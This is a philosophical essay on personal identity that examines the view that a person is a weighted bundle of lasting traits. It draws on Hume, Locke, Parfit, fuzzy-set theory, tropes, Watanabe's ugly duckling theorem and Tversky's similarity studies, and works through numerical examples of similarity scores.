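# Personal identity as a weighted bundle of traits

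## The question of personal identity and the bundle view

Philosophers use the term "personal identity" for a group of questions about what people are and what it takes for someone to remain the same person over time. Some of these questions are at least as old as Plato, who asked whether we outlive our bodies. They also matter in practice, because when we punish people for what they did years ago, hold them to old promises or save for our own old age, we assume that the same person exists throughout.

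According to bundle theories, a person is many smaller items related in the right way, and there is no further thing that has them. The weighted-bundle view is one of these theories. Its items are lasting traits, such as a temper, a skill or a value, and some count more than others towards being a given person. Most of the view's parts and most of its difficulties come from older theories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes several questions that are easy to confuse, and three of them matter most for the bundle view. The persistence question is what it takes for someone who exists at one time to exist at another. For example, if a woman of sixty finds herself in a school picture, what makes her that girl rather than the one next to her? The characterisation question is which features define someone as the person she is, which people in an identity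 crisis have become unsure of. The third question is what a person consists of. Candidates include an organism, a part of a brain, a soul and a collection of mental states, and philosophers have reached no consensus.

The characterisation question brings in something like weights, because people can attach different importance to the same features. Two people might both be philosophers, parents, men and cyclists, but one defines himself by philosophy and parenthood while the other cares only about being a man and a cyclist. Answering this question does not settle who persists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the questions as largely independent. A defender of the weighted bundle has a more ambitious aim, and hopes to answer all three with the same weighted traits.

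### Being the same and being alike

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguishes two meanings of "same". Numerical identity is being one and the same thing. Qualitative similarity is being alike in some or all respects, which two different things can be. For example, two new white billiard balls are exactly alike but numerically distinct. If someone paints one of them red, it no longer looks like the other ball or like itself the day before, but it is still numerically the same ball.

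We mix numerical and qualitative sameness when we talk about people. Parfit reads "After his accident, he is no longer the same person" as a claim about both: he is still the same man, but his character has changed, so the sentence only sounds like a contradiction. Similarly, someone may expect marriage to make a new man of him and still expect to survive it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is stricter. Asking whether a woman is still the person she was assumes that she existed then and exists now, so the question cannot be about whether she persisted.

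Numerical identity and likeness also differ in their logic. Numerical identity is transitive, so if A is B and B is C, then A is C. For example, if Bertie is Russell, and Russell is the author of *Why I Am Not a Christian*, then Bertie is that author. Identity is also usually understood to be all-or-nothing. Inexact likeness comes in degrees and is not transitive. In a long row of paint samples, each may look much like its neighbour while the two ends look nothing alike. A theory that bases persistence on inexact likeness therefore has to explain a transitive, all-or-nothing relation in terms of one that is neither.

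Likeness can still matter to identity, but how much change a thing can survive depends on what kind of thing it is. Parfit gives the example of an artist who repaints a self-portrait until it becomes a portrait of his father. The two portraits resemble each other more than a caterpillar resembles the butterfly it becomes, yet the repainting destroys the self-portrait, while the insect survives its change. On the weighted-bundle view, people would have to be more like portraits than butterflies in this respect.

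### Hume's bundle and the missing owner

The obvious alternative to a bundle view is that experiences belong to an owner distinct from them. Descartes held that every thought must have a thinker, and that the thinker must be an immaterial substance, a soul or pure ego, which has experiences but is not made of them. On this view, you exist for as long as your soul does, whatever happens to your memories and character.

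In *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume denies that we have any idea of a self that owns our perceptions, his word for whatever is present to the mind. He holds that every real idea comes from an impression, meaning an original sensation or feeling. The idea of a self that stays the same for a whole life would need an impression that also stays the same, but our impressions keep changing, as when pain gives way to pleasure or grief to joy. Perceptions also don't seem to need an owner, since we can distinguish each from the others and each could exist by itself. When Hume looks inward, he finds only perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, and writes that "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception". He concludes that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions".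 He compares the mind to a theatre where perceptions come and go, but adds that there is no stage on which they appear.

Hume argues that we take ourselves for single lasting things because the imagination passes so smoothly along a series of closely related items that we mistake the series for one object. We make the same mistake with a ship that has been repaired for years and an oak that has kept none of its original matter. For minds, the relations are causation and resemblance, and memory supplies the resemblance by calling up images of past perceptions.

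Hume's account of causation leads him to his best-known comparison, between the soul and a republic or commonwealth, whose members govern and obey one another and give rise to successors who carry it on. The same republic may change its laws and constitution as well as its members. Similarly, Hume says, a person may change character and disposition without losing their identity, so long as the parts remain linked as causes and effects. This allowance for changes of character makes it awkward to cite him as a forerunner of the weighted bundle view.

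Other passages are more helpful. Hume notices that a lost part matters in proportion to the whole: add a mountain to a planet and we still call it the same planet, while a few inches would make the difference in some smaller bodies. He also holds that the relations we rely on fade by insensible degrees, so that no standard fixes the moment when identity lapses, and disputes about that moment are merely verbal. (He had misgivings about his account by the time of the 1740 appendix to the *Treatise*.)

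Buddhist philosophers had reached a similar position long before. They analysed a person into five aggregates, or kinds of physical and mental element: bodily form, sensations, ideas, the elements of character, and consciousness. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, the monk Nāgasena tells the king that he is none of these, nor all of them combined, nor anything outside them. "Nāgasena" is a designation in common use, as "chariot" is for a pole, axle and wheels together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha*, most of the tradition kept the designation because life contains less suffering when present elements identify with later ones in the same series and so, for instance, avoid smoking. A minority, the Personalists, held that the person is ultimately real, and neither the same as the elements nor distinct from them.

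None of this rules out an owner whom nobody can observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Sāṃkhya school of Indian philosophy agreed that we never observe a self, but inferred one from our power to control every part of ourselves that we do observe. In eighteenth-century Britain, Thomas Reid objected, "I am not thought, I am not action, I am not feeling," and said he was something that thinks, acts and feels. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* (1987), Parfit accepts Reid's statement. He agrees that there are thinkers, because our language ascribes thoughts to thinkers, but argues that it does not follow that a thinker is something separate from brain, body and mental states.

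Parfit had also turned the dispute into one about evidence, which seems to me its most useful form. We could have found evidence for souls. A Japanese woman might remember life as a Bronze Age Celtic warrior and tell archaeologists where to find a buried bracelet, and thousands of others might have memories that check out as well. We might also find that brain damage either leaves a person's psychology fundamentally intact or replaces it completely, with nothing in between. We have found none of this, and the evidence shows that mental life depends on the brain and that damage can weaken psychological connections to any degree. A believer can still posit a soul that makes no observable difference, but then another soul could replace yours while you read this page and nobody, including you, would notice.

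### From memory to connectedness

John Locke argued that being the same person does not depend on having the same soul, though he did not deny that souls exist. In *Of Identity and Diversity* (1694), he defines a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing in different times and places. He holds that a person's identity reaches as far back as their consciousness of past actions and thoughts, whether one substance or several did the thinking. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought the prince's memories with it, the result would be the same person as the prince, though the neighbours would see the same cobbler.

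Later philosophers drew the memory criterion from this. Under that criterion, a past person is you if and only if you can now remember an experience she had then. It is uncertain whether Locke held exactly this view, but he did accept one of its harder consequences, that if I have permanently forgotten an action, I am the same man who did it but not the same person. Parfit thinks this is plainly false, because he put on his shirt this morning but cannot remember doing so.

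His repair lets memories form chains, so it is enough that you remember yesterday, and yesterday you remembered the day before, and so on back. It also adds other mental links, such as the one between an intention and the act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief or desire.

It helps to state the result in terms of person-stages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* defines a stage as a slice of a person with no duration at all. For traits a short stretch of time serves better, since nobody shows patience in an instant, so let a person-stage be a person as he or she is during one short stretch. Two relations between stages then need separate names:

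- *Psychological connectedness* is the number and strength of the direct mental links between two person-stages.
- *Psychological continuity* is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness between them, where "strong" means above a threshold that Parfit takes from ordinary daily life.

You have thousands of direct links to yourself yesterday and far fewer to yourself twenty years ago. Connectedness therefore comes in degrees, and strong connectedness is not transitive. Continuity is transitive because chains of links can be joined end to end, so Parfit offers it as the basis of a criterion of identity, provided it has the right kind of cause and no second person is also continuous with the original. Yet he thinks connectedness matters more. He first distinguished the two in *Personal Identity* (1971), using imaginary beings who reproduce by dividing. Each is as close to its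 immediate offspring as we are to ourselves tomorrow, but a remote descendant may have no direct link to the first ancestor, even though the two are continuous.

Reductionism is the more general thesis behind these definitions. Parfit's version is that a person's identity over time just consists in more particular facts, and that we can describe those facts impersonally, without presupposing that they concern one person. These facts are about a brain and body, thoughts, experiences and deeds, and the relations among them. To make this less alarming, he borrows Hume's comparison with a nation. France exists, but not apart from its citizens and territory, and once we know how the citizens live together on the territory, there is no further fact about whether France exists. Reductionists can disagree about which facts matter, with some choosing the continued existence of enough of the brain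 and others psychological continuity. They can also disagree about whether a person simply is the body and the series of events or is an entity distinct from them, as a nation may be distinct from its citizens without existing separately. Parfit prefers to say "distinct" because that fits our actual concept of a person.

Reductionism allows identity to be a matter of degree. If identity consists in relations that hold to varying degrees, then, as Parfit (1973) writes, it is "only in its logic 'all-or-nothing'; in its nature it has degrees".

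### Lasting traits in place of passing perceptions

Hume's bundle consists of momentary events, so he accepts that in sound sleep, when he has no perceptions, he "may truly be said not to exist". A bundle of traits persists through sleep, because a trait is a lasting feature of an agent, such as a disposition, value, belief, skill or memory. A sleeping pianist still has her skill, since she could play if someone woke her. The Buddhist list does include elements of character, but the Buddha argued that these too last no longer than the contact between sense and object that produces them.

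Parfit's account of psychological connectedness links events to traits. The direct links that make up connectedness include those between different expressions of a lasting characteristic, so two outbursts years apart can connect two stages of one bad-tempered man. Parfit leaves open how much a temper should count relative to a memory or a conviction.

In the weighted-bundle view, a person is a set of traits, with no separate self that has them. Each trait is present to some degree and has a weight, which is how much it counts towards being that person. Anyone, at any time, is that same person to the degree that their traits match the set, and matches in heavily weighted traits count for more.

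The bundle view is meant to explain three things that a soul, which is either wholly present or wholly absent, does not. The friends of a man with a brain injury may say he is not himself if he has lost his kindness, but would not say it if he had lost his French. The right answer to "is he still the same person?" can be "partly". And something of a teacher can live on in a pupil.

But two people who matched perfectly, like the billiard balls, would still be two people. The English philosopher Bernard Williams objected along these lines that psychological criteria make it hard to tell identity from exact similarity. Parfit replied by requiring causal continuity, meaning that the later mental states must come from the earlier ones. A defender of the weighted bundle can add the same requirement, and then the pupil keeps a share of the teacher only where the teacher's influence produced it.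 Or she can leave it out and concede that her degrees measure likeness rather than numerical identity.

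## How a weighted bundle of traits would be defined

To measure how closely a later person matches an earlier one, a defender of the weighted bundle needs a list of traits, a score for how strongly each person has each trait, a weight for how much each trait counts, and a rule for combining the scores and weights. Informal versions of the view don't include a formula. The one below is the simplest that fits the idea.

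### Levels, weights and a score

The *expression level* of a trait is how strongly an agent has it, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as strongly as anyone could. It describes a lasting tendency, averaged over occasions, since even very honest people sometimes lie. The *weights* sum to 1. A trait can have a high level and a low weight, as when someone loves chess but considers it a small part of who she is.

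The *similarity score* compares two bundles trait by trait. For each trait, take the difference between the two levels, ignoring its sign, and multiply it by the weight. Then add up the results and subtract the total from 1:

S(A, B) = 1 − (w₁|a₁ − b₁| + w₂|a₂ − b₂| + … + wₙ|aₙ − bₙ|)

Here a₁ is A's level for the first trait, b₁ is B's level for it, and w₁ is its weight. The score is 1 if A and B have the same level of every trait that counts, and 0 only if they are at opposite extremes on all of them.

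For example, suppose Anna at 20 is honest, curious, rather shy, devout and keen on chess. By 60 she has become less curious and more sociable, and has lost nearly all her faith and most of her interest in chess. Ben is a 20-year-old she has never met. The weights are made up, and people may dispute them.

| Trait | Weight | Anna at 20 | Anna at 60 | Ben at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
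| Curiosity | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sociability | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Faith | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Love of chess | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The weighted differences between the two Annas are 0.035, 0.075, 0.03, 0.12 and 0.05. They add up to 0.31, so the older Anna scores 0.69 against her younger self. Faith accounts for more than a third of that total. Honesty has over twice the weight of faith but contributes less because Anna's honesty hardly changed. Ben's weighted differences from the young Anna add up to only 0.065, so he scores 0.935.

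One way to get a verdict from a score is to set a threshold and count any two person-stages that reach it as the same person. Parfit set such a threshold for strong connectedness. He thought it implausible to define exactly how many direct links are enough, but suggested that half the number that hold over a day in nearly every actual life would be. With a threshold of 0.6 the older Anna is still the same person, and with 0.7 she isn't. Nothing about Anna seems to favour either number. *Subitisation of Self*, an informal essay on the fuzziness of "I", compares the self to a triangle in an optical illusion. The triangle survives the loss of one pixel and disappears when enough are erased, but how many it takes depends on which pixels are erased first.

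The alternative is to read the score itself as the answer, so that the older Anna is the same person as the younger to degree 0.69. That may be only slightly higher than the score for two strangers. If people's levels varied independently and evenly between 0 and 1, two strangers would differ by an average of one third on each trait, so their average score would be about 0.67 whatever the weights. A defender could rescale the scores so that the average stranger gets 0, but the older Anna would then get 0.07.

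The score also depends on the distances between levels, not just their order. If we squared every level in the table, everyone would keep the same rank on every trait, but the older Anna's score would fall to 0.65. So a defender has to claim that a step from 0.9 to 0.8 in honesty is as large as a step from 0.2 to 0.1, and also as large as the same step in faith, though we have no agreed unit for honesty or faith.

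### Degrees of membership and probabilities

In *Fuzzy Sets*, Lotfi Zadeh (1965) worked out the mathematics of classes that things can belong to by degrees. An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not, while a fuzzy set gives each thing a grade of membership from 0 to 1. For the class of numbers much greater than 1, for example, Zadeh suggests grades of 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He calls such a choice precise but subjective. On the weighted-bundle view, the person-stages that are the same person as the young Anna form a fuzzy set, and the older Anna belongs to it with a grade of 0.69.

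Zadeh suggests using two thresholds to turn degrees of membership in a fuzzy set into verdicts. A thing belongs if its degree of membership is at or above the upper threshold, doesn't belong if it is at or below the lower one, and is indeterminate in between. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, the older Anna would be indeterminate, which may be closer to what her friends would say than a plain yes or no.

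He also gives several ways to combine grades, and they produce very different scores for Anna. The *match* on a trait is 1 minus the difference in level. The older Anna's matches are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, and her similarity score is their weighted average, which always lies between the worst match and the best. Taking the smallest match instead would give her 0.2, her match on faith, and multiplying the matches would give her 0.05. A weighted average lets constancy in one trait make up for change in another, and someone who calls a friend "partly" the same person probably has something like that in mind. But a bundle of traits doesn't have to be scored this way, and a believer might well say that a woman who has lost her faith has lost what held her other traits together.

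The 0.69 is a degree of truth, not the chance that the woman of 60 is the girl of 20. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013) explain in *Fuzzy Logic and Probability* that a probability is a degree of belief in a claim that is either true or false, while a degree of truth belongs to a vague claim that can be more or less true. The tutorial *Relationship of fuzzy classifiers to statistical classifiers and neural classifiers* retells J. C. Bezdek's example of someone dying of thirst who has to choose between two bottles. One is labelled as having a membership of 0.9 in the class of drinkable fluids, and the other as having a 90% probability of being pure water and a 10% probability of being poison. The first might hold swamp water, which is unpleasant but nearly drinkable, while the second might kill the drinker. Similarly, someone who has all the facts about Anna's life may have no uncertainty left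 and still call her only partly the same person.

Different rules also apply to probabilities and fuzzy grades. The probability that the older Anna both is and is not the same person must be 0. With fuzzy grades, Zadeh's rule for "not" subtracts her grade of 0.69 from 1, so "she is not the same person" is 0.31 true. His rule for "and" takes the smaller of the two grades, so "she is and she isn't" is also 0.31 true. Some readers will find that absurd, though people do say such things about old friends.

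Probabilities of rival possibilities must also sum to 1, while grades need not. Dominitz and Manski (2026) rely on this difference in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, where a decision-maker can treat some states of the world as only partly possible. They point out that one degree of membership can change while the others stay fixed, which is impossible with a probability. Expression levels behave like memberships in this respect, so Anna can lose her faith without gaining anything else. The weights behave more like probabilities, so if her faith comes to count for more, something else must count for less.

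Not everyone accepts that we need membership grades as well as probabilities. Woodall and Davis (1994), in *Comments on "Editorial"*, replied to Bezdek that one can use probability in a way much closer to his use of membership, which weakens the case for membership. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) adopts Cheeseman's definition of vagueness as uncertainty about meaning. Speakers may mean different ranges of ages by "young", and the grade to which Mary is young is then the probability that the range includes her age. The paper argues that this definition is compatible with fuzzy sets.

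On this reading, if thresholds for "same person" varied evenly between 0 and 1, 69% of them would count the older Anna as the same person. The number is unchanged, but it now describes how we use a phrase, and nobody has to believe that anything about Anna herself is a matter of degree. A defender of the weighted bundle who wants to make a claim about people, and not only about English, has to argue against this reading.

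### Two informal versions

In *Fuzzy Experience Theory*, Joe Strout, who wrote in the 1990s about uploading minds to computers, changes Locke's memory criterion in two ways. He replaces memory with "experience", meaning everything that has influenced the brain, including genes, personality, habits and skills such as driving. He also makes identity a matter of degree, so that two people are the same person to the extent that they share experience. Strout shares nearly all his experience with whoever began his essay, so that person was him. In *The Issue of Personal Identity* (1997), he refers to a common history instead, and concludes that he is not quite the same person as he was at ten and that two strangers are not the same person at all.

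Strout assigns no weights, and it is unclear how he would measure the overlap. He also claims that no two people today have any experience in common, because they always differ at least in point of view. But if genes count as experience, identical twins seem to have a good deal in common. The claim can be right only if having something in common means having the very same influence, and not two influences that are exactly alike.

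*The Fuzzy Pattern Theory of Identity*, a LessWrong post by the blogger plex, comes closer to a weighted bundle. Plex treats "I" as a concept centred on one's present self. An arrangement of matter is closer to the centre the more it resembles the present self in the ways the present self values. Most people care a lot about their memories, so a version of them without those memories would be far from the centre. An Olympic athlete may care unusually strongly about her body, so an injury would move her further from the centre than it would move most people. If you turned into a hippopotamus but kept your memories and ways of responding, you would probably consider the hippopotamus a better example of you than a human body without them.

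In this report's terms, the present self sets the weights under plex, so the score can depend on whether the younger or the older self makes the comparison. At 20, a woman may give her faith a large weight and conclude that little of her will be left once she loses it, while at 60 she no longer minds the loss.

A commenter on the post objected that he could stop being a student or an atheist at will, and that he would be the one giving these traits up, so none of them could be him. plex agreed that the commenter would be the one making the changes, but expected them to happen gradually, each taking him further from his present self. This seems right, but it means that the one giving up the traits can only be the rest of the bundle.

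Strout requires a match to have a common history, but plex accepts any sufficiently faithful clone as you "however it originated". plex rejects causal links to past and future selves as a basis for identity, arguing that they break down in unusual cases.

### The resembling stranger

Ben is a problem for anyone who agrees with plex. He scores 0.935 against the young Anna, while the older Anna scores only 0.69, so he meets any threshold that the older Anna meets. Changing the weights does not help, because Ben is closer to the young Anna than the older Anna is on all five traits. The older Anna even scores higher against Ben (0.755) than against the young Anna. Yet if Anna borrowed money at 20, the lender should ask the 60-year-old Anna to repay it, and it would be ridiculous to ask Ben.

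A list of more than five traits would make a perfect match unlikely, but not impossible. Real people have thousands of traits, including memories, and Ben has none of Anna's memories. Suppose we add a sixth item, memories of Anna's early life, with levels of 1 for the young Anna, 0.8 for the older one and 0 for Ben, and shrink the other weights in proportion. The older Anna then scores higher than Ben once memory has a weight of about 0.23. But a stranger who happened to have all of Anna's traits, and also seemed to remember her childhood, would still score 1.

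It is correct to answer that he would not really remember it, but this answer relies on something other than likeness. According to Parfit, I remember an experience only if I seem to remember it, I had it, and my apparent memory causally depends on it in the normal way. Parfit imagines a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall and later hears from his companion what the companion shouted just before. Years later, the climber seems to remember the shout. He did hear it, but people never remember their last few experiences before such a blow, so his apparent memory comes from his companion's report and is not a real memory.

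We can require the same of every trait. A later trait then counts only if it depends on the earlier one, meaning roughly that if Anna had been less honest at 20 she would have been less honest at 60. Since the weights sum to 1, the similarity score equals the weighted sum of the matches, and we can put a causal factor into that sum:

R(A, B) = w₁c₁(1 − |a₁ − b₁|) + … + wₙcₙ(1 − |aₙ − bₙ|)

Here c₁ is 1 if B's level of the first trait depends in the right way on A's, and 0 otherwise. Ben's traits don't depend on Anna's, so he now scores 0. The older Anna keeps her score of 0.69 if all her traits depend on their earlier levels. If she had given up chess completely in her thirties and a grandchild had taught her to like it again from scratch, she would lose the 0.05 that chess contributes and score 0.64.

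Parfit distinguishes three versions of the psychological criterion by the causes of psychological continuity they accept. The narrow version requires the normal cause, the wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause. He doubts that we need to choose between them, and compares the question to the case of an artificial eye that sends the brain the same signals as a natural one. Even if we refuse to call the result seeing, he argues, it is just as good. A defender of the weighted bundle can likewise argue that it is just as good for traits to survive by unusual means as by the normal ones.

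She cannot adopt all of the narrow version, though. On that version, a radical change of character does not interrupt continuity of character if it has a normal cause, such as growing older, a response to experience or the person's own decision. Direct tampering with the brain does interrupt it. But the formula takes 0.12 off the older Anna's score for her lost faith whether she reasoned her way out of it or a surgeon removed it. If the difference matters, as I think most people would say it does, the formula needs a further rule for changes that a person brings about herself.

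The causal requirement rules out Ben, but not a copy of Anna, whose traits would depend on hers, or a pupil who got his honesty from her.

### General features or particular instances

Causal dependence links Anna at 60 to Anna at 20, but it does not explain why two perfectly matching people who live at the same time are two. That explanation depends on what traits are. If honesty is a *universal*, a feature that many people can have at once, then Anna and Ben at 20 share a single honesty. If it is a *trope*, a particular instance of a feature, then Anna's honesty and Ben's are two things, however alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tropes*, this difference matters to anyone who thinks things are nothing but bundles. Two perfectly matching bundles of universals would contain the same items, so they would be a single bundle, while two bundles of tropes can match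 perfectly and still be two.

Max Black's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (1952) gives the standard test case. It is a dialogue in which speaker B imagines a universe containing only two exactly similar spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter. The spheres share all their qualities, and they also share all their relations, because each is the same distance from a sphere just like itself.

Before B describes the spheres, speaker A argues that any two things, a and b, must differ, because only a has the property of being identical with a. B answers that this means only that a is a. When A says that the spheres are in different places, B replies that we call the places different only because different spheres occupy them. A wants to name the spheres Castor and Pollux, but nobody can pick one out to name it without entering this universe and so changing it. Finally, A holds that a difference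 nobody could verify is meaningless. B replies that we can know there are two things without being able to tell them apart, since a pair of similar magnetic poles produces a characteristic field even if we cannot examine the poles separately.

In the dialogue, B also imagines a universe in which everything has an exact double at an equal distance on the opposite side of a central point, so that there are two Napoleons. They would score 1 against each other on any list of traits, whatever the weights. Under the causal requirement, each older Napoleon would continue the younger one on his own side, but only if we already assume that there are two. If traits were universals, the two Napoleons would be one bundle, and so one man.

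Some philosophers suggest that what seem to be two exactly similar spheres might be only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* reports Ian Hacking's suggestion that there might be a single sphere in a curved space, so that a journey to "the other one" leads back to where it started. John O'Leary-Hawthorne suggests a single sphere with two locations. A tiny difference between the spheres would refute such replies. Robert Adams imagines a row of spheres that are exactly alike except that one has a scratch. There are clearly several spheres, and it is hard to believe that space would have had a different shape without the scratch. Similarly, if one Napoleon had a scar that the other lacked, there would clearly be two men, and it seems absurd that healing the scar could leave only one.

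So a defender of the weighted bundle has good reason to choose tropes, but it is hard to say what makes Anna's honesty a different trope from Ben's. We cannot say that it belongs to Anna, because Anna is supposed to be nothing more than her traits, and the explanation would be circular. Some philosophers tell tropes apart by their location, but most hold that nothing further explains the difference. On the second view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, two exactly similar tropes could apparently swap places without any detectable difference. Anna's honesty might be in Ben tomorrow and his in her. This is awkward for people who reject souls on the grounds that nobody would notice if one soul replaced another. Jonathan Schaffer has tried to rule out swaps with David Lewis's theory that what could have happened to a thing depends on its closest counterparts in other possible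 worlds. The closest counterpart of Anna's honesty is always the honesty that is still in Anna, so no swap is possible.

In a related proposal, Peter Simons divides the bundle into a *nucleus* of tropes that depend on one another and a *halo* of tropes that depend on the nucleus. A thing could have had different versions of the tropes in its halo. This division is stricter than one between heavy and light traits, because a thing cannot exist without its nucleus, whereas Anna could lose all of her honesty, her heaviest trait, and her score would fall by only 0.315.

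### Traits that change one another's meaning

The formula adds up traits separately, so a change in one trait counts the same whatever the others are like. This is doubtful, because the effect of one trait depends on the others. For example, courage makes a kind person more likely to help when helping is dangerous, but it makes a cruel person more of a threat to others.

Suppose that Carl is brave (0.9) and hardly ever cruel (0.1). In one possible future he becomes cruel (0.9) and stays just as brave. In another he becomes equally cruel but also timid (bravery 0.1). No choice of weights can make the timid Carl closer to the present one on a weighted sum, because both future Carls match him equally badly on cruelty and the brave one matches him perfectly on courage. Carl's friends might disagree. They knew his courage as a willingness to stand up for people, and in the brave and cruel Carl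 it has become a lack of fear about what will happen to him if he hurts them.

We can represent their judgement by adding a compound trait, ruthlessness, defined as courage multiplied by cruelty. Its value is 0.09 for Carl now, 0.81 for the brave and cruel Carl, and 0.09 for the timid and cruel Carl. With weights of 0.2 for courage, 0.3 for cruelty and 0.5 for ruthlessness, the brave Carl scores 0.40 and the timid one 0.60.

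A second option is to let the weights vary, so that courage counts for less in someone cruel. Zadeh defined weighted combinations of fuzzy sets in which the weight can differ from one object to the next, so the mathematics is available. But two stages of one life could then have different weights, and we would need to decide which weights to use when comparing the stages.

A weighted sum can represent traits that interact if we are free to choose its terms. But a list of 50 traits has 1,225 pairs, any of which might need its own weight, and some combinations of three or more may matter as well. With that many weights to adjust, a defender could fit almost any set of judgements about who is the same person as whom, so the fit would be very little evidence that people are weighted bundles.

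## What decides how much each trait counts

Weights give a defender a lot of freedom, but we can't avoid them by just counting the features that two people share. If every possible feature counts, any two people who differ at all share the same number of features, so the count can't show who is more alike. Counting only some features is already a way of assigning weights, because it gives the rest a weight of zero.

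### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if we count every feature, any two different things are as alike as any other two. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

The proof starts from basic categories, which are the most specific descriptions available, so everything falls into exactly one of them. If we describe people only as honest or dishonest and as devout or not, there are four basic categories, including "honest and devout" and "honest but not devout". A feature is any set of basic categories. Honesty, for example, is the set of those two.

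With m basic categories there are 2^m features, since each category can be in or out of a selection. Any two people in different categories share a feature if the selection includes both their categories. Each of the other m − 2 categories can be in or out, so the two people share exactly 2^(m−2) features.

In the example, m is 4, so they share 4 of the 16 features. The young Anna is honest and devout, and the older Anna is honest but no longer devout. They share being honest, being honest or devout, being honest or not devout, and a trivial feature that everyone has. The young Anna also shares four features with an unbelieving swindler: being honest or not devout, being devout or dishonest, being honest if and only if devout, and the trivial feature.

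In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson argues that several principled ways of counting only genuine properties fail. The restriction is meant to exclude cases like "honest if and only if devout", which nobody would call a trait. If we drop the properties that nothing has, any two different things still share the same number. If we keep only the basic categories, they share none. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted "and" properties but rejected "or" properties. But being honest is equivalent to being either honest or both honest and devout. So if honesty and being both honest and devout are properties, honesty is an "or" property and Armstrong has to reject it. The same argument applies to any pair of properties that one thing has, so each thing ends up with at most one.

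Blumson concludes that we should keep all the features and weight them. Weights can do anything that a restricted list can, because leaving a feature off the list is the same as giving it a weight of 0.

Equal weights don't avoid the problem either, because the result depends on how finely we divide the traits. With equal weights for her five traits, the older Anna scores 0.62 against her younger self. If we replace honesty with truthfulness, fair dealing and keeping promises, all at the same levels as honesty, she scores 0.70, although nothing about her has changed. Parfit's proposal to count direct psychological links has a similar difficulty, since someone has to decide what counts as one link.

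Logic puts only weak limits on the weights. Blumson requires "honest and devout" to count for at least as much as "honest", and "honest or devout" to count for no more than "honest". Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Nelson Goodman thought they reflect what is important to us, while David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others. Lewis's best examples of natural properties are the masses and charges of particles, which are not much help in comparing people. The weights for people's traits therefore have to come from importance, which leaves open who decides what is important.

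### How people weigh features in practice

Psychologists have studied the weights that people use when they judge likeness. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represented each thing as a set of features and proposed this formula for how similar a is to b:

S(a, b) = θf(features of both) − αf(features of a only) − βf(features of b only)

Here f measures how much a group of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights that can vary with the task. Tversky suggested that we focus on whatever we mention first, which makes α larger than β. A less prominent thing should then seem more similar to a prominent one than the prominent one seems to it.

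His subjects were Israeli students. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to Red China, and only 3 preferred the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. The ratings averaged higher when the less prominent country came first. A similar asymmetry appeared when 32 people judged whether two briefly flashed letters were identical. They mistook a simpler letter, such as F, for a standard letter that contained all its lines, such as E, 17.1% of the time, and made the reverse mistake 12.4% of the time.

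The similarity score cannot reproduce this with one set of weights, because it comes out the same in both directions.

The wording of the question also matters. In one group of 30, 67% chose West and East Germany as a more similar pair than Ceylon and Nepal. In another group of 30, 70% chose the two Germanys as the more *different* pair. Tversky explained this by proposing that people give more weight to shared features when judging similarity and to distinctive features when judging difference. If so, "Is she still the same person?" and "Has she become a different person?" may get inconsistent answers.

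Tversky also reported that the other options in a comparison change the weights. He asked two groups of 35 people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. He thought that Norway led people to group the Scandinavian countries together, which gave more weight to the features that set those countries apart from Austria.

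This finding has not held up well. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments with larger samples and a plan registered in advance, and found an average effect of 4.75%. Norway might have taken votes from Sweden without making Sweden seem less like Austria, so they also asked people to rank all the options. That way, someone who put Norway first still had to place Sweden above or below Hungary. They found no effect in the pooled rankings.

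Their criticism doesn't apply to the results about direction, which involve no third option. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found further evidence that weights shift. People judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No fixed set of weights can produce these judgements, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. So asking people how alike two person-stages are is unlikely to reveal a single set of weights that they always use.

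### The agent's own concerns

plex lets the present self set the weights. *Surviving, to Some Degree* works out a more careful position of this kind. We usually suppose that you should care about a future person because she will be you. On what *Surviving, to Some Degree* calls a desire-first view, she will be you partly because you care about her, or about the relation between you, in the right way.

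Caring in the right way involves desires about both your future and your past. You want someone who resembles you in certain respects to carry on from you, and you want others to treat her accordingly, for instance by letting her keep your possessions. You also want to have come from earlier stages that resemble you in certain respects. These desires depend on two attitudes that the view treats as basic, namely anticipating some future experiences and regarding some past stages as your origin.

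One argument for this is that it assumes fewer facts. The links between stages come in degrees, so some further fact would have to set the exact point at which survival stopped, and desire-first theorists see no reason to believe in such a fact. They allow that a person's desires could set the point, but only if that person cared exactly where it was, and few people do.

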